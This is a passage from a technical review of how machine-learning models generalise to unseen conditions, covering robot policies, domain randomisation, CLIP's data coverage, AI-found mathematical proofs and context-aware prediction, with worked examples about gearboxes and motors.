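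Other groups have found the same pattern. *HubEgo-100K* describes an experiment that varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of unique samples fixed. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and with 104 it approached that of a model trained on data from the test homes.

In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in simulation with a cup-stacking task. They spread a fixed total of 1,000 demonstrations over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds, which differed in objects, layout and background. Success in 100 unseen scenes kept rising with the number of worlds. With 1,000 worlds, each had one demonstration on average, far fewer than the 50 that Lin and colleagues recommend, so the useful number per condition seems to depend on the number of conditions.

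Large increases in variety can also bring modest gains. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), raising the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 improved the success rate with new camera positions from 0.27 to 0.43, or about eight percentage points per tenfold increase.

### Variety in the right parameter

A hundred training conditions that differ only in speed provide no information about load. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent for robots in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They took π0.5, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, and trained it further by reinforcement learning to pick up objects in simulated homes.

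Some of the networks practised with one object in a growing number of scenes, and others with a growing number of objects, each in one scene. Adding scenes helped most in new scenes, and adding objects helped most with new objects. Varying the objects eventually raised success above π0.5's original level for both new scenes and new objects. Varying the scenes barely raised it above that level for new objects, even with 16 scenes. Every task contributed the same number of attempts, so differences in the amount of data do not explain these results.

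Korniak and colleagues found that new objects were harder than new scenes, the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found. This is probably because Lin and colleagues tested new objects of a familiar type, such as another bottle, while Korniak and colleagues tested new types, such as a knife after training on ladles and pots. A new type of object may need a different grasp, whereas a new scene mostly changes the camera image.

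When the number of objects and scenes in training increased together, to 144 tasks, success rose by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 with new objects. Training on a single task had made the network worse with new objects. But each task came with 200 attempts, so the networks trained on more tasks also had more data, and this part of the experiment does not separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data.

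The gains also depended on the training method. The best results came from training a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward an action will lead to, and then adjusting the robot's policy towards actions with high estimates. Retraining the policy on its own successful attempts helped much less with new objects. Even the best method made the robot much worse with wine bottles, with success falling to 12% after training on 144 tasks. Leaving the policy unchanged and using the critic to choose among 32 candidate actions gave 44% success. Most of that gain appeared when the training set first included bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers.

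### Covering more states within the same conditions

Demonstrations by skilled people mostly show the task going well. Gu and colleagues found that, in a fixed set of simulated worlds, adding more demonstrations soon stopped improving the robot's success rate, but adding corrections for its failed runs raised it again. The corrections came from the same worlds but covered situations that the successful demonstrations had missed.

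In the four-room experiment of Weltevrede and colleagues, agents that explored more did better from new starting situations. The experiment isolated the effect of exploration by giving all the agents the same training situations and the same 500,000 steps. Each agent chose its actions at random at first, and the share of random actions then fell to 1%, over the first 50,000 steps for some agents and over as many as 500,000 for others. A replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training draws its samples, kept every step. The agents therefore had equal amounts of data from identical conditions, but those that explored for longer had visited more of the grid.

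One test changed only the agent's starting position and direction, so the agent began in places it could have reached in training. An agent that explores widely can practise from those places, even if its best routes never pass through them. The other test also moved the doorways between rooms to arrangements no agent had seen. Exploring for longer improved the scores in both tests.

The agents could not have reached the new doorways during training, however much they explored, so the improvement there needs another explanation. The researchers froze the network's early layers and retrained the rest on a narrow set of good routes. The advantage of the more widely explored data survived, which suggests that exploration had improved the features these early layers compute. *Explore-Go* (2024) gives an example of how this could happen. If an agent sees only good routes, a background colour may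 coincide with the right action, and the network can learn to rely on the colour. Visiting more states breaks the coincidence. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) makes a related argument, comparing the extra states to the altered copies of images that people add to training sets.

More data even hurt test performance in one of Weltevrede and colleagues' experiments. They continued training to a million steps but ended random exploration at 500,000. The buffer filled with repetitions of good routes, and scores on the test situations began to fall. When they instead sampled evenly from all distinct state-action pairs in the buffer, the test scores kept rising.

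These results come from a very small environment. *Explore-Go* turned the idea into a method that begins every training run with pure exploration, and tested it on Procgen, a set of computer-generated video games. The method helped in some games but not in others.

### Domain randomisation

Simulators make new conditions cheap. Domain randomisation is the practice of training a network in a simulator whose settings keep changing, in the hope that the real world will resemble one more variation. It usually works as follows:

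1. Engineers choose which simulator parameters to vary. Some affect appearance, such as lighting and texture, and others affect motion, such as mass and friction.
2. They choose a range for each parameter, often with all values in it equally likely.
3. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws a new value for every parameter.
4. The policy acts in that version of the world, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the reward.
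5. After many runs, the engineers try the policy on the real system. If it does badly, they change the ranges and train again.

*Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) writes the goal as a formula. With c for the drawn parameters and J(π, c) for the expected total reward of policy π under them, training looks for the policy that maximises

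Σ p(c) · J(π, c)

where p(c) is the probability of drawing c. As *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) points out, the method assumes that the real system's parameters have a probability above zero, so that they lie somewhere inside the ranges. The arithmetic for fifty parameters shows how easily that assumption can fail if each range is a little too narrow.

In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) trace the visual version to 2017, when an object detector trained only on synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A year later, researchers trained a policy for pushing objects in a simulator while varying mass, friction, damping and delay, then transferred it to a real robot without further training. For a four-legged robot, varying the dynamics was not enough, and the team first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors. If a simulator leaves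 out an effect, varying its existing parameters over any range will not reproduce the real machine.

The choice of which parameters to vary during training also matters. In *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*, Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot and tested them in five altered simulations. Varying the robot's limb lengths generally worked better than varying quantities such as friction, even though the true lengths were known. Engineers usually measure limb lengths carefully and vary the other quantities.

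*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) showed that the distribution chosen for these parameters strongly affects real-world performance. Some methods now set the distribution automatically. One widens the ranges as the policy improves, and its developers used it to train a robotic hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Another adjusts the distribution until simulated movements match recorded ones. But engineers still set most ranges by trial and error, according to He and Xu.

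Making the training ranges very wide can make a controller less accurate. Suppose the controller that sets the voltage of the gearbox's motor has neither a load sensor nor a memory. The lightest machinery needs 10 volts to accelerate at the intended rate, and the heaviest needs 20. If training penalises the squared error and all loads are equally likely, the best single choice is 15 volts, which is wrong by up to 5 volts. If the engineers extend the range to machinery that needs 30 volts, the best choice becomes 20, and the lightest machinery gets twice the voltage it needs.

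A policy that is safe in every condition can be mediocre in most of them. For example, if too high a voltage could break the gears, the only safe choice is 10 volts for everything, and machinery that needs 20 volts will accelerate at about half the intended rate. Some methods train for the worst conditions in the range, or add an opponent that pushes the robot off balance. He and Xu conclude that such caution is worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

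A controller with a memory can avoid much of this loss of performance. It can apply a moderate voltage, observe how quickly the shaft speeds up, and then choose a voltage that suits the load. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) derived limits on how far a policy trained with domain randomisation can fall short of the best policy for the real system. They proved that, under mild conditions, transfer can succeed without any training data from the real system. Their theory also suggests that memory is important.

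### Creating data for nearby conditions

Sometimes engineers have data from only one condition, but know the equations that govern the machine. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar propose a way to use those equations in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*. Their method starts from the Bellman equation, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to estimate how good an action is:

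Q(s, a, c) = E[ r + γ · Q(s′, a′, c) ]

Q is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s under context c. It equals the expected value of the immediate reward r plus the value of continuing from the next state s′ and next action a′. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Both r and s′ depend on the context. The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces this dependence with a straight-line approximation around the trained context c₀. For a machine whose next state is fully determined by its current state and action, the researchers can take a recorded step and calculate roughly what would have happened in a nearby context c:

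new s′ = s′ + (∂s′/∂c) · (c − c₀)

new r = r + (∂r/∂c + ∂r/∂s′ · ∂s′/∂c) · (c − c₀)

The derivatives come from the known equations. The reward has two corrections because the context can affect it both directly and through the changed next state. The policy then trains on the altered steps, with the new context as one of its inputs.

The linear approximation quickly becomes inaccurate away from the training condition. For example, if a fixed push raises a shaft's speed by 1/c, where c is the inertia of the attached machinery, and all the recordings come from c = 1, then the derivative of 1/c at that point is −1 and the linear estimate of the speed gain is 2 − c.

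| Inertia c | True speed gain | Straight-line estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 1.2 | 0.833 | 0.8 | 0.033 |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.0 | 0.500 |
| 3.0 | 0.333 | −1.0 | 1.333 |

At first, doubling the distance from the trained context roughly quadruples the error. With twice the inertia, the estimated effect of the push is zero, and with three times the inertia, the push is estimated to turn the shaft backwards.

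Chapman and colleagues proved that the error in Q follows the same pattern. For a fixed policy, it is at most K · |c − c₀|² / (1 − γ), where K is larger when the dynamics and rewards curve more sharply. The error is therefore guaranteed to stay within a tolerance ε if the new context c is within √(ε(1 − γ)/K) of the trained context c₀. Dividing ε by four halves that distance.

The proof also requires that small differences between states do not grow too quickly. With γ = 0.99, the value in most of the experiments, they can grow by at most about 1% per step. The pendulum in one of those experiments doesn't meet this requirement, because a small tilt from upright grows by about 3.5% per step if nothing corrects it. The bound therefore doesn't establish how far the method works in practice.

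The researchers created data only 0.1 away from the trained context, c₀, and then tested much farther away. They compared the method with ordinary training at c₀ and with domain randomisation over the same small neighbourhood. A simulated cheetah trained with the method to run at a target speed of 2 did nearly as well at every target down to 0, which is twenty times as far from the trained speed as the created data. Above 2.6, ordinary training did better. For a pendulum trained with a mass of 1, the method did worse than ordinary training once the mass exceeded about 1.6. For a cart that balances a pole, ordinary training did better when gravity changed. The usable distance thus varied with the task, the parameter and the direction of the change.

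The method performed about as well as domain randomisation overall, and better for some pendulum targets. In these tests, though, the equations that supplied the derivatives could also have simulated the new contexts exactly. The method is more useful when the recordings come from a real machine and the engineers have only an approximate model of it, but Chapman and colleagues did not test that case. It also needs a known context and smooth dynamics. If a heavier load makes a gear slip, the behaviour changes abruptly, and derivatives calculated before the slip do not predict the change.

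## Whether large pretrained models escape the limits of their data

Engineers who record data from a gearbox, or calculate more from its equations, add operating conditions a few at a time. Developers of large pretrained models instead gather hundreds of millions of examples, mostly from the internet, and train a network on all of them before anyone chooses a use for it. Such models often do well on tests for which they received no labelled examples. This may be because their training data are broad enough to cover the test conditions, or because large models learn rules that hold beyond their data. The most tightly controlled tests of these explanations used models that link images to text.

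### Classifying images by their captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them online. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Each training step works as follows:

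1. The training program takes 32,768 image-text pairs.
2. The networks convert every image and every text into a list of numbers.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between each image and each text, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.
4. It adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion false ones.

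To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the caption most similar to the image. The probability of class k is

P(k) = exp(s · sim_k) / Σ exp(s · sim_j)

where sim_k is the similarity between the image and the caption for class k, the sum runs over all classes j, and s is a scale that training sets to at most 100. If s is 100 and the similarities are 0.30 for a dog, 0.27 for a fox and 0.22 for a cat, the output is about 95% dog and 5% fox.

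CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photos. CLIP used none of those photos as labelled examples. Its accuracy still depended on how closely the wording of the captions resembled its training data. Single-word captions are rare in that data, so writing "A photo of a" before the class name improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%.

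Radford and colleagues called this zero-shot transfer, but noted that the term usually refers to unseen object categories, while they meant unseen datasets. They collected CLIP's training data with 500,000 search queries, taking up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. The queries included every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes, so the training data were not designed to exclude ImageNet's categories.

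### Accuracy and the number of examples

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how performance depends on the number of training examples of each concept. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects but also scenes and actions. In each of five training datasets, they counted the image-caption pairs in which a concept appeared both in the caption and, according to an image-tagging network, in the image. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

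For CLIP, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count f:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f

Suppose b is 10 percentage points and accuracy is 40% on concepts with 1,000 examples. Reaching 50% then takes 10,000 examples, 60% takes 100,000 and 70% takes a million. Collecting that many examples is hard because most concepts are rare. More than two-thirds of them appeared almost negligibly often relative to the size of the collections.

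The relationship held in two controls. In one, the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million and trained CLIP again. Accuracy was substantially lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of the count. The relationship also held for models trained on 30 million artificially generated image-text pairs. Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap tended to be smaller for larger models.

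The researchers found the trend by comparing different concepts. They did not add examples of one concept and measure the change in accuracy, so rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. For instance, a wormsnake looks like many other small snakes. The trend line also cannot be extended to a concept with no examples, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Removing similar images, then a whole style

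CLIP recognises drawings far better than networks trained only on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is because CLIP's training data contain close matches to the test drawings. They used ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, and a public web collection in which 3.1% of those drawings had near-duplicates.

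The researchers combined about 200 million images from the web collection with ImageNet. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and removed every web image that was more similar to the drawing, 8.3 million in total. Retraining CLIP on the rest lowered its accuracy on the drawings from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the drawings. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

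However, the procedure left many other drawings in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that a similarly pruned collection still held at least 11 million renditions, their term for sketches, paintings and other images with simplified textures. They tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 31,000 images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and kept 57 million images that the classifiers identified as photographs with 98% precision. They then trained CLIP from scratch on this set and on others of the same size.

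| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing some of CLIP's natural training images with renditions more than doubled its accuracy on renditions and hardly changed its accuracy on natural images. Collecting more natural images did not close the gap. At every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, CLIP trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as CLIP trained on a random sample.

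Still, 17.8% is far better than guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions left in the training data by mistake, since 98% precision would leave about a million images of other kinds among the 57 million. But the more natural images a training set contained, the fewer renditions CLIP needed to reach a given accuracy, so some of what it learned from natural images carried over to renditions.

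Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result with larger training sets, because the ratio of 0.4 was so stable. Udandarao and colleagues found a smaller gap for larger models, which is some reason to doubt this, although they tested rare objects rather than a missing style. Both studies used models that are small compared with those of 2026.

### Robots in unseen buildings

For robots, the equivalent of a web-scale model is a policy trained on many robots, buildings and tasks, often together with images and text from the web. *π0.5* (2025) describes such a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. All of its tests took place in environments absent from the training data. The researchers made numerical comparisons in mock homes, where they could repeat the same conditions, and ran the final test in three real homes. The training data did include the same types of robot and kinds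 of household chore.

This was also the policy in the experiment with 3 to 104 training locations, in which performance in unseen homes approached that of a model trained on data from the test homes. Both explanations fit that result, because with more training homes, a new home is more likely to closely resemble one of them, and the network also has more opportunity to learn which differences between homes don't matter. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the training homes most similar to each test home and retrain, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with images.

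In 2026, Korniak and colleagues trained π0.5 further in simulated homes and found that success in a new room does not guarantee success with a new type of object. The table compares what was new in three sets of tests.

| Tests | Place | Objects | Task | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2024 | New | New examples of familiar types | Same as in training | Data came from hand-held grippers |
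| *π0.5*, 2025 | New homes | Items in those homes | Familiar kinds of chore | Familiar type |
| Korniak and colleagues, 2026 | New simulated scenes in some tests | New types in some tests | Picking up, as in training | Same as in training |

None of these tests involved a new kind of task. A policy that tidies an unfamiliar kitchen can work in a new place, but that is little evidence of whether it could learn to repair the sink.

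### What counts as covered

Whether the training data "cover" a test image depends on whether one counts images, concepts, styles, or combinations of concept and style. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the training data might contain a near-copy, other sketches of dogs, sketches of other animals together with photographs of dogs, or only photographs.

This helps explain why the two experiments on drawings gave different results. The 2023 experiment removed the closest matches but left sketches of other things, so it came close to testing unseen combinations. In the 2024 experiment, the style itself was missing from the training data. The two accuracies are not directly comparable because the training sets and tests differed, but the drop was much larger when the model could not rely on combining familiar parts.

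As with the gearbox's parameters, if the effects of the parts add, covering each part is enough, and that takes far less data than covering every combination. A collection of hundreds of millions of images can easily contain every part and still lack many of the combinations.

The parts must also appear in a form the network can use. An image of a wormsnake with the caption "my holiday" doesn't connect the animal to its name. In the collections Udandarao and colleagues studied, the image and caption shared no listed concept in 5% to 36% of pairs.

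Image styles have no sharp boundaries. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether a tattoo, or a small sketch on an object in a photograph, should count as a drawing. In 2024 they used texture as the criterion and added an "ambiguous" class, which included about a quarter of the web images at the classifiers' default settings.

If a gearbox monitor is trained on recordings from thousands of plants, those recordings might include 3000 rpm on machines of other designs but not on the plant's own design. Text can also contain a rule that applies beyond the recorded conditions. An engineering textbook gives the frequency at which gear teeth mesh as the number of teeth times the shaft's rate of rotation. A language model could apply that formula at 30,000 rpm even if nobody had recorded a gearbox at that speed.

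### Proofs that no training data contained

It is hard to show that something was absent from web-scale training data. Open problems in mathematics are an exception, because nobody has a solution to include. In November 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which polynomials are hard to compute.

The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, which have nearly identical formulas. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 100 × 100 matrix, a computer can find the determinant in roughly a million steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent of an n × n matrix grows faster than any power of n. In *I’ve been drinking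 wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) and OpenAI's as the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The proof checker Lean has verified versions of both proofs.

Models can therefore produce correct solutions that their training data lacked. But in this case the data thoroughly covered the problem and many of the tools. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of a method by Volker Strassen. An argument about matrix rank settles one case. Diagonalization, which Fortnow surveyed in 2000 and Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book", settles the other.

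Other AI proofs also build on earlier work. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams working on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026 relied heavily on work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. In another example, OpenAI's model proved that at least six colours are needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. People had earlier proved a minimum of five by finding a graph with 1,581 points. The model's proof uses colourings whose regions have a well-defined area in a weakened sense, not the larger graph that Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, at first assumed it had found. Mathematicians had studied the ordinary version of such colourings for decades, but using the weak version to prove a result about all colourings was new.

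These cases fit the view that the models combined familiar methods in new ways, though such a combination can itself require a substantial idea. Aaronson describes the step before the diagonalization as a "highly nontrivial" compression. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, according to a *New Scientist* report cited in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026). Most human mathematics also builds on known methods. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) makes this point by joking that AI merely combines known ideas while most mathematicians come up with new ones.

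Large-scale search probably explains part of the success. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for its fluid-flow proof, at a cost of millions of dollars. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models had solved fewer than 10% of the problems they were given. They must therefore have attempted more than 3,700.

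Search with a checker only works if the model proposes good steps often enough. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps. If each proposed step is right 90% of the time, about one attempt in 190 succeeds, and 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct proof. If each step is right only half the time, about one attempt in 10¹⁵ succeeds, and 10,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail. Agents that share partial results can do better, but only if some of their proposals are useful.

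For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model translated each argument into Lean, a formal proof checker, only after finding it, so the checker may not have guided the search.

Fortnow expects this approach to fail on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he argues that there are no good approaches to build on, so applying more AI won't help much. His record gives some reason for caution, since he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

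A more direct test would be to retrain a model from scratch without any text that uses a technique such as diagonalization and see whether it could still find the proof. That would be the mathematical equivalent of removing all drawings from CLIP's data. It would be much more expensive, and researchers would have to decide which texts count as using the technique.

Even if large models do learn rules that hold beyond their training data, their success in mathematics will not automatically carry over to diagnosing machines in new conditions. The proof checker Lean can reject a faulty proof however unfamiliar the subject, but engineers whose plant has never run its gearbox at 3000 rpm have no comparable way to reject a wrong diagnosis at that speed unless they have a physical model they can trust under those conditions.

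## Why knowing the operating condition can improve predictions

More training data cannot remove an error caused by a missing input. Suppose a network predicts the torque y that a motor needs to give its shaft an acceleration x. The correct torque is y = c·x, where c is the inertia of the attached machinery. Half of the training recordings come from light machinery with c = 1 and half from heavy machinery with c = 3, but the network receives only x.

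At x = 5, the correct torque is 5 in half of the recordings and 15 in the other half. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 10, which is wrong by 5 every time. For any x, the best prediction is 2x, and its mean squared error is

½ · (x − 2x)² + ½ · (3x − 2x)² = x²

A larger network or another million recordings would not change this error, but a network that also receives c can output c·x and make no error.

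Imperfect evidence about c removes part of the error. Suppose the network receives a signal that identifies the machinery correctly 90% of the time. When the signal indicates heavy machinery, the best prediction is 0.9 · 3x + 0.1 · x = 2.8x. The mean squared error falls from x² to 0.36x².

### Other inputs as evidence about the condition

If no sensor measures c, other inputs from the same machine may still provide evidence about it. For example, if operators accelerate heavy machinery more gently, a run of low accelerations suggests that c = 3. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea by giving the predictor both x and an estimate of p(x), the marginal distribution of inputs in the current condition, computed from unlabelled samples.

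Blanchard and colleagues proved that if p(x) determines p(y | x), the best predictor of this kind does as well in each condition as a predictor designed for that condition alone, and it needs no labels from that condition. The motor does not meet this requirement if operators use the same accelerations for light and heavy machinery, because p(x) is then identical for both.

The researchers built a synthetic test that meets the requirement. Each condition was an ellipse filled with points and tilted at a random angle between 45° and 135°. A point's label depended on which side of the ellipse's long axis it lay. All the ellipses had the same centre, so the average position of the points gave no information about the tilt. The average product of the points' two coordinates indicated the direction of the tilt, since it was positive when the ellipse leaned right and negative when it leaned left.

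The training sets had 16 to 256 ellipses with 8 to 256 points each. A standard method that pooled all the points and ignored the tilt did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Marginal transfer learning did much better, and improved with more ellipses and more points per ellipse.

It also had lower errors than pooling when predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from new patients' voice recordings and when matching simulated radio signals from new launches to the right satellite. It did better than pooling in nearly all settings when sorting blood cells from new people. Blanchard and colleagues used kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms, but a neural network can take the same two inputs.

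### Three criteria

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, by Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, works out when a set of extra inputs can help. It uses conditional mutual information, I(A; B | x), which measures how much learning B reduces the uncertainty about A when x is already known, and is zero if B adds nothing. In the motor example, the torque for a given acceleration has two equally likely values and c determines which is correct, so I(y; c | x) is one bit.

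Let S be a set of further inputs from the same condition as x. The three criteria are:

1. I(S; y | x) > 0, meaning that the set adds information about the output.
2. I(S; c | x) > 0, meaning that the set adds information about the condition.
3. I(y; c | x) > 0, meaning that the condition adds information about the output.

The first criterion is the benefit that engineers want. The theorem relates it to the other two:

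- If the second criterion fails, so does the first. Extra accelerations that reveal nothing new about the machinery cannot improve the torque prediction.
- If the third criterion fails, so does the first. Identifying the machinery is useless if it makes no difference to the torque.
- If S determines c exactly, the third criterion is enough to guarantee the first.

The proof relies on S being related to y only through the condition c. Once x and c are known, the other accelerations give no further information about the torque. The information S adds about y therefore cannot exceed the information c adds about y or the information S adds about c. If either of these is zero, S adds nothing about y.

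When S determines c exactly, S contains all the information in c, so it is at least as useful as c for predicting y. The second criterion then holds whenever the third does. If x alone determined c, c would add no information about y beyond what x provides.

Without exact identification, the second and third criteria can both hold while the first fails. Müller and colleagues give a counterexample, adapted here to three plants. The input x is gearbox speed, which is spread evenly from 0 to 2000 rpm in plants A and B and from 1000 to 3000 rpm in plant C. Plants A and B have different outputs at the same speed below 1000 rpm, but above that the relation between speed and output is the same in all three plants.

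Knowing the plant improves predictions below 1000 rpm. Only plants A and B run that slowly, so the distinction that matters is between those two. A set of speeds helps to tell plant C from the others, but it cannot tell A from B because their speeds have the same distribution.

### When an ideal predictor gains nothing

Under pure covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in every condition. The third criterion is therefore not met, and knowing the condition does not improve an ideal predictor's predictions.

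Knowing the operating condition may improve a model that is too simple to fit the true relationship between input and output, even when that relationship is the same everywhere. Suppose the output is x², and inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at one site and from 1 to 2 at another. The best single straight line for both sites has a mean squared error of about 0.089. A model that receives the site's name can use a separate line for each, which cuts the error to about 0.006. The name would not improve a model that could already fit the curve.

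Müller and colleagues warn that such a model can make the criteria appear to hold when they don't. A weak model or a shortage of data can also hide a real benefit.

Context also gives an ideal predictor no advantage if x already reveals the condition. An ideal predictor could work out the speed of Han and colleagues' gearbox from the main peak in its vibration spectrum, so a speed sensor might add nothing in principle. A real network may not have learned to do this, and supplying the speed makes its task easier. A load sensor is more likely to add information, because load mainly affects the strength of the vibration, which a fault can also change.

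### Tests of the criteria

Müller and colleagues trained five networks on each dataset. Three predicted the output, one from x alone, one from x and a set of other inputs, and one from x and the true condition. The other two predicted the condition, one from x alone and one from x and the set. They compared the networks' scores to estimate whether each criterion holds.

| Dataset | Condition identified from one input | Condition identified from a set | Did the set improve predictions of y? |
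|---|---|---|---|
| Five overlapping groups of points | 85.5–90.8% | 100% (32 points) | Yes |
| Object size in synthetic images | 43.8–50.0% | 98.0–99.6% (128 images) | Yes |
| PACS (objects in four image styles) | 99.7% | 100% (4 images) | No |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects in four styles) | 86.2% | 98.5% (4 images) | No |

In the first dataset, y rises with x within each group, but groups with a higher average x have a lower average y. A single line fitted to all the points therefore slopes down, an example of Simpson's paradox. With the set as an extra input, the network could identify a point's group and use that group's rising line to predict y.

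The synthetic images showed squares and circles, and the network had to predict their size. The true size was the visible size plus a constant that depended on the condition, as if the images came from microscopes with different calibrations. The background colour gave some information about the condition, but the colours of different conditions overlapped too much to identify the condition from one image.

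Context failed to help on the two photographic benchmarks for different reasons. In PACS, a single image was already enough to identify its style almost perfectly. In OfficeHome, context helped identify the style, but even the true style label did not improve object recognition. Both tests used image features from CLIP, which had already learned from images in many styles, so a network trained from scratch might have benefited more from context.

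### Information about a condition and extrapolation to it

The criteria concern the information available in a given mix of conditions. They do not guarantee that a network will learn a dependence on c that holds for values missing from its training data. In the motor example, the training data contain only c = 1 and c = 3, and several rules fit them perfectly:

| Learned rule | Output at c = 1 | Output at c = 3 | Output at c = 2 | Output at c = 5 | Squared error at c = 5 |
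|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c·x | x | 3x | 2x | 5x | 0 |
| x if c is below 2.5, otherwise 3x | x | 3x | x | 3x | 4x² |
| (c + 0.5 · (c − 1)(c − 3)) · x | x | 3x | 1.5x | 9x | 16x² |
| 2x, ignoring c | 2x | 2x | 2x | 2x | 9x² |

The first three rules all eliminate the error of x² on the training data, but at c = 5 the third is worse than ignoring c. Knowing the inertia exactly does not help the engineers choose between these rules, because the recordings show the torque at only two values of c.

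Müller and colleagues' experiments show the same gap. They left each of the overlapping groups out of training in turn and tested on it. Linear models with context did well even on the groups at the two ends. The centres of the groups lie on a straight line, so a linear function of x and the set's average is the right form for this dataset. More flexible networks sometimes failed to extrapolate to an end group, though the data contained the same information.

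They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on three seasons and testing on winter. Within the trained seasons, context reduced the mean squared error slightly, from 2.21 to 2.09. In winter, the error was 6.08 without context and 5.7 with it, a difference within the variation between training runs. The network's summary of the set differed enough from the training seasons to identify winter as new, but this was not enough to predict winter rentals correctly.

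Guarantees for new conditions need further assumptions. Blanchard and colleagues assume that new conditions come from the same random process as the training conditions. One term in their bound on the error in new conditions shrinks with the square root of the number of training conditions, but not with more samples per condition. Deliberately changing a machine's speed from 2000 to 3000 rpm breaks the assumption, because the new speed does not come from the process that produced the training speeds.

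Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, proved separate results for trained and new conditions. Their network receives a sequence of unlabelled inputs from one condition and predicts each one's label from that input and all the earlier ones. In a trained condition, as the sequence grows, an ideal network's error approaches that of a predictor given the condition, provided the sequence eventually reveals everything about the condition that matters for the prediction. That predictor has lower error than pooling whenever I(y; c | x) > 0, Müller and colleagues' third criterion.

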